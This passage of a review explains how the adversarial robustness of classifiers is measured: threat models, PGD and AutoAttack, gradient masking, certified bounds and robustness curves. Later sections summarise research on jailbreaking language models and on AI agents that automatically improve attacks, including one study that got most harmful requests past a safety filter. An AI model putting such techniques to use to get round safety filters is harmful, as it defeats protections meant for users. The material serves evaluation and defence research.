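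Carlini and colleagues agree that small-distance rules poorly match real threats, but defend them as a research tool because precise rules let other people check a claim and prove it wrong. They also expect a classifier that fails under small alterations to almost certainly fail under more realistic rules, so a defence must pass the simple test before anyone trusts it to pass a harder one. The two groups largely agree, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Gilmer and colleagues concede that clear rules made follow-up research much easier, but object that the best defences under these rules seem not to work under others.

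The argument for simple rules is most convincing for photographs, where a realistic attacker can make any small change and many large ones. It is less convincing for software, network traffic and sensor readings, where a small change to the numbers a classifier receives may not match anything an attacker could send. A failure under the simple rules may therefore never occur in actual use.

### Could the altered input exist?

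A tester can alter the numbers that the classifier receives (a feature-space attack), or alter the real object and let the system calculate the numbers (a problem-space attack). *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises an influential list of four requirements for problem-space attacks: the attacker must have some way of making the change, the object must still do what it did before, the change must survive any processing before the classifier, and the result must look plausible. Real changes also have side effects. Adding one web address to an app may mean adding the code around it, which alters other features too.

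Features can also depend on one another. For example, bytes per packet is the number of bytes divided by the number of packets, so an attack that changes only one of the three produces values that no real traffic could have. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that all five attacks it tested on security classifiers ignore such constraints. Li prevented changes to features outside the sender's control, but did not check that packet counts remained whole numbers, that related features agreed, or that the altered traffic still did any harm. Li acknowledges this and describes the results as closer to a real attack but not equivalent to one.

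A study at the particle-physics laboratory CERN shows how much such checks can matter. CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, uses bent crystals, called crystal collimators, to steer stray particles into an absorber. Each crystal works only at a precise angle, so operators rotate it while two sensors record particle losses. A neural network examines successive windows of the recording for signs that the crystal has reached that angle. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested how well this network withstands small disturbances in the signals.

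Before the network receives a window, software rescales each sensor's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pads short windows with zeros. An attack tool usually alters the values after this step. Suppose the raw values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the tool raises the middle one to 0.1. The mean is no longer 0, so no raw signal could have produced these values. The tool may also alter the zeros at the start of the window, where there is no signal.

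The network labelled 93.9% of the 296 unaltered test windows correctly. According to the attack tool, 9.5% of the windows withstood its attack. The researchers then converted each altered input back into a raw signal and ran it through the real software. They counted a success only if the signal stayed within the noise limits and still changed the network's answer. With this check, the share of windows that withstood the attack rose from 9.5% to 76.7%, because about 199 of the tool's 268 successes failed the check. The researchers also ran an attack that took the rescaling and the zeros into account from the start, and 79.4% of the windows withstood it both before and after the check.

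The 79.4% figure measures stability rather than robust accuracy. The network mislabelled 18 of the unaltered windows. Robust accuracy could be from 73.3% to 79.4%, depending on how many of those 18 answers stayed the same under attack.

The assumed shape of the noise also affects the score. Fink and colleagues let most of the disturbance affect both sensors together, as fluctuations in the beam do, and allowed only a small separate disturbance in each. When they replaced this pattern with a single limit on every value, the score fell to 66.9%, and the check did not change it. This is odd because the check should have rejected noise without the shared pattern. The paper mentions checking the zeros and the limits for each sensor, so the check may not have covered the pattern itself. If it did, the attack that gave 79.4% must have missed many errors.

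Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report a similar comparison for malware, from a competition in which every Android detector had to keep its false alarm rate at or below 1%. In one test, the attacker could change up to 100 entries in the list of an app's features. In the other, the attacker could alter up to 100 features of real apps, using methods meant to keep them working. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught.

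| Detector | Unaltered malware | Altered feature lists | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59–60% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Attacks appear to weaken DeepTrust, the researchers' own system, severely in one test and barely affect it in the other. SecSVM beats C-PCT on altered feature lists, but C-PCT catches three times as much malware as SecSVM when the attacker has to alter real apps. The choice between those two detectors would therefore depend on which test was used.

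The limits of real apps can't be credited with the whole difference, because the attackers also differed in knowledge and access. The attacker who altered feature lists knew which features the detectors used and could query the detectors without limit, seeing a confidence score each time. The attacker who altered apps knew neither the detector nor its features. A better-informed attacker might get many more working apps past DeepTrust, so its 77.7% is evidence of robustness only against uninformed attackers.

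Even tests that alter real apps can be invalid. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies had overstated their success because they checked that altered apps would install and start, but not that the apps still behaved as before.

### Adverse conditions without an opponent

The disturbances to signals at CERN's collimators come from the beam and the electronics, not from an attacker. Fink and colleagues searched for the worst disturbances because a wrong label could lead operators to stop the crystal at a poor angle or repeat a scan. The altered signals are still adverse samples because an algorithm chose them to cause errors. Random noise of the same size would have produced corrupted inputs instead. The same blurred photograph can be either, depending on whether the tester picked the blur at random or searched for one that fools the classifier.

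Searching for the worst case can be worthwhile even without an opponent, because random tests rarely reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. If a determined search finds no failure, that is much stronger evidence than random testing gives that accidental noise will not cause one. But a low score in such a search is weak evidence of how often accidents will cause errors, as with the medical-image networks that Wang and colleagues describe.

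Random corruptions and newer data are worth testing and scoring separately. The Android competition included a test on newer data, with no attacker involved. The organisers trained the detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022, using a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. DREBIN came first with 0.793, just ahead of DeepTrust with 0.782, and C-PCT came last with 0.616. However, DREBIN had caught less than 4% of the deliberately altered malware.

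## How are adverse samples found, and why are scores often too high?

A threat model defines which changes an attacker may make, but the tester still has to find one that causes an error. Trying every allowed change is usually impossible, and random changes rarely work, so testers tend to use the classifier itself to guide the search. A poor search finds few errors, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. This is a common problem. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were wrong.

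### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts an input to raise the classifier's loss. The loss is a number that is low when the classifier confidently gives the correct label and high when it gives a wrong one. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, but PGD keeps those parameters fixed.

The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the input, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. If the attacker may change every value by up to ε, the search runs as follows:

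1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes one round of this as a single formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

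$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the input after $t$ rounds, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is the projection.

Suppose an input has two values, both 0.50, and the classifier is right whenever the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.2$ is positive. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.10, and the step size is 0.04. Lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ both reduce the score, so PGD does both. For simplicity, the search in the table starts from the original input.

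| Round | Input after projection | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.10 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | −0.10 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.60 | −0.20 | Wrong |

In the third round, the step moves the values to 0.38 and 0.62, and the projection brings them back to the limit. A tester who stopped after one round would have called this input robust.

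The best direction never changes in this example, but in a neural network it changes from point to point, so PGD must recalculate the gradient every round. It can still reach a point that no small step improves on, so testers repeat the search from several random starts. Durgule tested networks that recognise items of clothing, using 20 rounds with steps of a quarter of ε. Each image got three random starts and counted as robust only if all three searches failed.

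### AutoAttack and query-only attacks

PGD has settings to choose, and a bad choice weakens it. AutoAttack, the package that Salvatore and colleagues used for their robust accuracy scores, was meant to remove most of that choice. It combines four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the loss that most developers use in training.
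- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, and succeeds if the distance is within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.

The second loss is there because the scale of a network's scores alone can make cross-entropy fail. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the first label is correct. When the network converts these scores into probabilities, the two wrong labels together get about 33%. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 preserves their order, so every input keeps its label and the network is exactly as robust as before. But the wrong labels now get a probability of about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the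 cross-entropy is then also zero, so PGD does not move.

The difference of logits ratio avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

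Square Attack is one of many query-only attacks, which submit inputs and use only the classifier's outputs. They simulate an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier, and they need more queries if it returns only a label instead of a score. They are also a useful check on PGD, which has more information because it uses gradients. If a query-only attack finds errors that PGD missed, the tester should suspect a problem with the gradients.

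Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that when AutoAttack's developers first used it to re-test more than 50 defended models, they got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Talluri also reports that a later attack, designed for a kind of misleading gradient that AutoAttack handles badly, did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### Upper and lower limits

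A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled, because anyone can run the altered input through it and see the error. Since a failed attack may have missed an altered input that would cause an error, measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value.

A lower limit requires proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a program called a verifier proves that no allowed alteration causes an error. For the two-value classifier above, if the attacker can change each value by up to ε, the score can fall by at most 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. With ε = 0.05, it falls from 0.30 to 0.05 at worst, so the label stays correct under any attack within this limit.

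Proofs are harder for more complicated classifiers, and many verifiers save time by using conservative checks. Calzavara and colleagues describe methods for tree ensembles that never certify a vulnerable input but may fail to certify a safe one. In their example of three voting trees, the attacker can fool either of two trees but never both at once. A verifier that examines each tree separately would find that two of the three can be fooled, and would not certify the input even though it is safe.

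Verifiers usually leave some inputs undecided. The hypothetical classifier A, for example, withstood every alteration tried on 630 of 1,000 inputs. Suppose a verifier can certify 540 of those 630.

| Inputs (of 1,000) | Status |
|---|---|
| 540 | Proved robust |
| 90 | No attack found, no proof found |
| 370 | Shown to fail |

The true robust accuracy is between 54% and 63%. A stronger attack might lower the upper limit, and a better verifier might raise the lower one. If an operator needs 50%, A is good enough whatever happens to the 90 undecided inputs. If the operator needs 60%, the two figures don't show whether A is good enough, though the attack score of 63% alone would have suggested that it is.

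The two limits can be made to meet by choosing a classifier that is easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues train tree ensembles in which thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. An allowed change to a feature can then cross its thresholds in at most one tree, so attacks on separate trees never conflict. The verifier can find the smallest change that fools each tree, combine the smallest of these until a majority of the trees is wrong, and check whether the total is within the budget. This takes seconds on ordinary hardware and gives an exact answer, but the restriction on thresholds lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

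Certified accuracy holds only for the stated threat model and depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

### How a search can fail

Some defences make the gradient useless for finding the classifier's errors without removing those errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a value of 104 makes no difference, because it still rounds to 100. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays where it started. An attacker who knows about the rounding can raise 104 to 106, so that the classifier receives 110 instead of 100.

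The usual remedy is to run the defence as it is, but calculate the gradient as if the step with no useful gradient had returned its input unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. The gradient it gives is only approximate, but it often points in a useful direction.

Running an attack for too few steps has a similar effect. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) mention two published defences that were evaluated with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Step size matters too, since ten steps of ε/100 each can change the input by at most a tenth of the allowed maximum, ε.

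Some defences also add new random noise to every input, so the gradient differs each time and a single calculation may point the wrong way. Testers therefore average the gradient over many random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

Lastly, evaluators may use an attack that doesn't account for the defence. Pintor and colleagues describe a defence that compressed images as JPEG files before classifying them. Its evaluators removed the compression, attacked the remaining network, and then tested the altered images on the full system. Those images had been designed for a different classifier, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail too. The same problem arises when a defence includes a detector of altered inputs and the attack is not designed to evade it.

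An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any evaluation and regard tests without one as of very limited use. They argue that standard attacks with default settings have a good chance of working badly on a new defence, because people developed and tuned them against older ones. They advise testers to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks and then change the attack accordingly. This takes some discipline, because testers have often spent months trying to make the defence work.

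### Warning signs

A tester can detect many of these failures by looking at how the search behaved. Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks.

| What went wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is unusable | It is zero, or calculating it produces an error | Approximate the part that causes the problem |
| The gradient is unreliable | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
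| The program discards a success | The final sample fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best sample instead of the last |
| The search stops too early | At least 1% of the total improvement in loss came in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The sample fools the simplified classifier but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
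| The search gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

For the second check, the tester draws $s = 100$ random points within a distance of 0.001 of the input and calculates

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the input and $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$-th random point. If $V$ is 0.1 or more, the loss is too jagged for its gradient to be a reliable guide.

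The last check in the table is the simplest to run and requires no understanding of the defence. It removes the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. The attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so errors certainly exist, and a search that cannot find one is broken.

The third problem was that many attack programs returned the last sample they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Pintor and colleagues found this in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, so it could have inflated scores in any evaluation that relied on them.

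They recommend checking the gradients on a few inputs before the main attack, since a full run is wasted if the gradients are useless. After the run, the tester checks for the other problems, fixes any that appear and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the checks find nothing, the tester has ruled out some known mistakes, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

Durgule's results suggest that such diagnostics can't also measure robustness. Networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar curves of average loss during the attack, and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks better, but measuring that is close to counting errors. The study used one small network design and one dataset.

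### Defences that scored lower when tested again

Published advice has not been enough to prevent mistakes. Pintor and colleagues note that other researchers re-tested 13 defences that appeared after the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, and found that their robustness had again been overestimated. A fair re-test has to keep to the threat model that the defence claimed to resist. It may be useful to know that a defence fails against larger changes than it was built for, but this does not refute the original claim.

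TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on altered inputs. It balances accuracy on unaltered inputs against resistance to altered ones. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES training runs sometimes produce a network that does far better against PGD than against AutoAttack. Some difference is normal because AutoAttack is stronger, but a disproportionate gap means that the PGD score overstates the network's robustness.

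Developers often use a quick PGD test to decide which version of a network to keep, so an inflated score could lead them to keep a weaker one. Talluri attributes the inflated scores to gradient masking that arises unintentionally under certain training settings, including the batch size, the learning rate and the weight given to resisting attacks. Developers who use TRADES should run a stronger attack before they choose between versions.

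Diffusion-based purification is a more complicated example. It uses a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise meant to mask the attacker's changes to an incoming image, then uses the diffusion model to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The best-known version is DiffPure.

This defence is difficult to attack properly. Computing an exact gradient through every cleaning step takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can shrink to almost zero or grow out of control along the way. The noise also differs on every run. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives these as the reasons AutoAttack fails against such defences. To save memory, some earlier evaluations had approximated the gradient or left the cleaning steps out of the calculation.

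*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attacked DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, using exact gradients averaged over the defences' randomness. Both did worse than their developers had claimed. The paper also reports cases where the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised defences was weaker than the standard version, so choosing that version does not guarantee a stronger test. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure with its own adaptive attack. In one configuration DiffPure labelled 90.49% of unaltered images and 45.83% of attacked ones correctly, and in another 93.50% and 41.21%. Purification still helps under this attack, since a standard undefended network can drop to 0%, but it fails on more than half of the attacked images.

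Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all random outcomes can give the attack a poor direction, and that concentrating on the outcomes in which the defence is vulnerable works better. They also point out that testing each altered image once underestimates the risk if the attacker can submit it again.

The second point matters for any randomised detector. If an altered input gets through with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once in $k$ attempts is

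$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 10%, a test that submits each input once will record about 90% accuracy, but an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of success. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a bank that locks an account after one failed attempt, and the 20-attempt figure is more relevant to an upload filter that anyone can query all day.

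In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the high scores of diffusion-based purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once. They report that the defence collapses when both problems are corrected. They also prove that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly manipulates the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so the cleaning step produces images that the classifier gets wrong. Talluri reports that the *DiffBreak* attack also succeeds when the defence purifies each image several times and takes a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues judge the defence more harshly than the 46% in *ADBM* would suggest, and the difference probably depends in part on how many chances the attacker gets.

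### The same attack in different software

Testers rarely write attacks themselves, so a score also depends on the software they download. *AttackBench* (2024) is a benchmark that runs each attack on the same classifiers with the same limit on queries, counting both runs of the classifier and gradient calculations. Without such a limit, an attack can look better just because it has more computing time. The benchmark also keeps the best sample each attack finds, which prevents successful samples from being discarded.

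*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack receives an optimality score, based on how close it comes to the best result that any of the attacks achieved over a range of budgets. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result at every budget. A few attacks did consistently well, including APGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack.

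But APGD did well only in some software. On a standard set of small photographs, it scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other programs crashed under certain conditions. A report that names the attack but not the library and its settings is hard to interpret, because two testers using APGD could reach very different conclusions about the same classifier.

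An attack that needs somewhat larger changes than necessary will get a low optimality score, but it may still find nearly all the errors if the budget is generous. A low score therefore does not translate directly into an error in robust accuracy. The risk of overestimating robust accuracy is greatest for classifiers that resist attacks fairly well, because their errors are hard to find.

### Language models

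Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation has become harder now that so much research concerns large language models. For an image classifier, the tester can calculate whether an attack succeeded and follow the gradient to a better one. Text is made of separate words and symbols, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and gradients are a much poorer guide. Rando and colleagues say that the strongest attacks often come from human experts, whose work can't be repeated thousands of times like an automated attack.

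It is also hard to measure whether a model's answer is harmful. Researchers often have another language model judge this, and some judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence can score almost perfectly because it contains a filter similar to the judge, which blocks the answers the judge would mark as harmful and misses the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Companies update many models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

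Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing harm is simpler than classifying images, because a model should never give certain answers in any context. They respond that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that someone can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. They also consider the objection that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

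A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak. *AgentDyn* (2026) tried several simple, well-known attacks on GPT-5-mini, and none succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. Attacks that the researchers designed by hand for the test scenarios succeeded 2.1% of the time. The paper treats these low rates partly as a sign that attack development has fallen behind defence development.

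The argument is weaker for a filter that only labels messages as safe or unsafe. Such a filter is a classifier, so the tester can count its errors in the usual way. Searching through possible messages remains difficult, as does making sure that an altered message would still serve the attacker's purpose.

### AI agents as testers

The search for adverse samples is becoming easier to automate. In the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), AI agents had to write working attacks on published image defences, and each attack was scored by how many images it changed successfully. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code.

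*Claudini* (2026) instead had agents improve the attack algorithms themselves. The agents started with more than 30 earlier methods and their results. Without human involvement, they repeatedly proposed a change, tested it within a fixed computing budget and examined the outcome. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a filter from OpenAI that anyone can download. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best earlier method got 47.5% past the filter, and the agents' best method got 80% past it. The share of requests the filter blocked therefore fell from 52.5% to 20%, although nobody had changed the filter.

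Forty requests is a small sample, and the lower score has a margin of error of about 12 points. But a second run, without access to the first run's results, reached 75%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The attacks required full access to the model, which an outsider would not have if the owner kept the filter private.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing methods, and new ideas were rare. This suggests that older scores are too high, because testers who ran published attacks with their usual settings missed many errors that a patient search would have found. The paper argues that research by agents, as an automated form of adaptive attack, should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

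That seems a reasonable minimum where the tester can run the complete defence and count successes automatically. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) also reports gains against AI agents that carry out tasks for users, with attacks succeeding on an average of 47.0% of new test cases, up from 32.8%. However, the agents in *Claudini* did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. If no existing attack fits an unusual defence, an agent's search may fail mainly because the library lacks a useful starting point, rather than because the defence is robust.

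## Is accuracy at one attack strength enough?

A robust accuracy score is measured at one perturbation budget. If a network labels 60% of images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps, the score does not show its accuracy at 4 or 12 steps. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. It starts at clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and never rises, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as the whole curve instead of a single point on it.

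### Curves that cross

The table gives invented robust accuracies for two models.

| Budget ε (steps) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 94% | 82% | 66% | 34% | 10% |
| Model Q | 80% | 73% | 64% | 46% | 30% |

P is more accurate up to an attack budget of ε = 4, and Q is more accurate at 8 and 12. A tester who tried only ε = 4 would choose P, and one who tried only ε = 8 would choose Q, even though both measured accuracy correctly.

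This happens with real models too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small networks trained in different ways to resist attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies:

| Training method | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
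|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with wider margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the defences at an attack budget of 1 step and last at 8 steps. Risse and colleagues checked 22 recent conference papers on robustness and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

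They also proved that testing a few more budgets does not guarantee that the classifier that is more accurate at those budgets will be more accurate at others. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, someone can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other is more accurate at every budget in the second. Such extreme reversals are unlikely on real data.

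### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

An attack with a fixed budget gives one point on the curve, so the tester has to run it again for every other point. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. If $d(x_i)$ is the size of that change for input $x_i$, or zero if the classifier already gets the input wrong, the whole curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big].$$

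For example, if five images have distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 2, 40% at ε = 4 and 20% at ε = 8.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned APGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack. The new attack starts with an estimate of the distance to the nearest error and searches within that distance. It shrinks the distance after a success, widens it after a failure, and keeps the smallest successful change so far.

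An attack may not find the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the measured curve is an upper limit. To tighten it, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the smallest distance any of them found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. If one attack finds distances of 5 and 3 for two images and another finds 4 and 6, the frontier uses 4 and 3.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built combinations that need less. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack moves the result furthest toward the frontier per added query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks, then tested them on 13 held-out networks. Eight of these were for CIFAR-10 and five were for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand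 categories. The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the held-out networks.

| Norm | As close or closer to the frontier over the whole curve | As strong or stronger at the usual ε | Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

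Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack is still marginally better for ℓ∞ at the budget most researchers use. The whole-curve comparison may also slightly favour the new method. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below these lines, they overstate the accuracy and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

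A more serious limitation is that every attack in the pool relies on gradients. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

### How much do rankings change?

The RobustBench leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their accuracy against AutoAttack at a fixed budget. To see how much the choice of budget matters, Scionis and colleagues ranked their 30 networks at ten different budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ changes, all ten moved by at least two places.

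Some of these moves matter little in practice. Two of the best CIFAR-10 defences scored 67.9% and 67.8% at the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an operator would lose nothing if they swapped places. Whether the ranking changes below or above the usual budget is more informative. For ℓ∞, the researchers observed only one pair of defences whose curves crossed above the usual budget, so most of the reordering seems to happen below it. At very small budgets, the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy. An ℓ∞ leaderboard is therefore more likely to mislead an operator whose attackers stay below its budget than one whose attackers exceed it.

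### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the whole curve instead. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance measured across all the models. The curve for these distances, called the defence frontier, describes an imaginary classifier that is as hard to fool on each image as the best real model for that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier.

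The area under a complete curve equals the average minimum distance, so the index is easy to calculate by hand. Here is an invented example with three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average distance | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 86% |
| Model S | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 71% |
| Defence frontier | 5 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 100% |

A new model that is very robust on one image would raise the frontier and lower both scores, but R would stay ahead of S because the DOI ranks models by average distance and the frontier only sets the scale. In the real tests, the ranking also depended little on computing time. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm gave the same ranking at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

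With the index, the tester doesn't have to choose ε for the ranking, but still has to choose a norm, and that choice can matter more.

### Robust to one kind of change, fragile under another

The table shows how four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences ranked by DOI under each norm.

| Trained to resist | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| ℓ1 changes | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
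| ℓ0 changes | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |

The best defence under ℓ∞ is below average under every other norm because different norms allow different images. The usual ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 colour values across their full range, while the usual ℓ∞ limit is about 3% of the range for each value. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values by the ℓ∞ limit adds up to about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. Training against the images allowed by one norm therefore leaves out many allowed by the other.

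Text filters behave similarly. Salman and colleagues retrained their BERT spam filter on messages with inserted letters or invisible characters. It then caught at least 96% of spam with other typing-style alterations that were not in its training data, but only 79.7% of spam with look-alike letters. Training on every kind of alteration raised the figure for look-alike letters to 99.5%.

Averaging over kinds of attack can hide such a weakness. At the usual budgets, the defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 66.5% for ℓ∞, 62.7% for ℓ2 and 7.8% for ℓ1. The defence trained against all three norms had 35.5%, 58.9% and 40.3%. Each figure is the lower of the defence's scores against AutoAttack and the 12,000-query combination. The averages are close, at 45.7% and 44.9%, but an attacker who can choose the norm can reduce the first defence's accuracy to 7.8% or lower. Neither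 test reduced the second defence's accuracy below 35.5% under any of the three norms.

In the tests by Salman and colleagues, the ranking of the original spam filters depends on whether they are compared by their average or worst results. Across eight kinds of alteration that survive delivery to a phone, the BERT filter caught 89% of spam on average and 41.3% at worst. A filter based on an LSTM, an older type of neural network, caught only 71% on average but 49.7% at worst. An equal-weight average is the right measure only if the spammer picks alterations at random.

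This gap between average and worst case has been known for some time. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. It divided each model's accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically against the same attack, so a score of 100 means the model matched that network. The highest average score was 67.8, but the highest worst-case score was 3.3. A model's worst-case score is its lowest across all 180 combinations of attack and strength, so a single extreme attack can determine it. Even so, the two scores responded differently to changes in training. In one experiment, longer training raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score, while adding synthetic training images raised the average and had little effect on the worst case.

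Newer methods do better when they train for the specific norms in the test, but progress is slow. *S2O* (2026) reports the share of CIFAR-10 images that each of four methods labels correctly under all three attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). With the larger of its two sets of budgets, a method from 2019 reached 35.6% and the new method 37.5%. A method from 2022 reached only 25.5%, although its average accuracy over the three norms was less than 5 points below the new method's.

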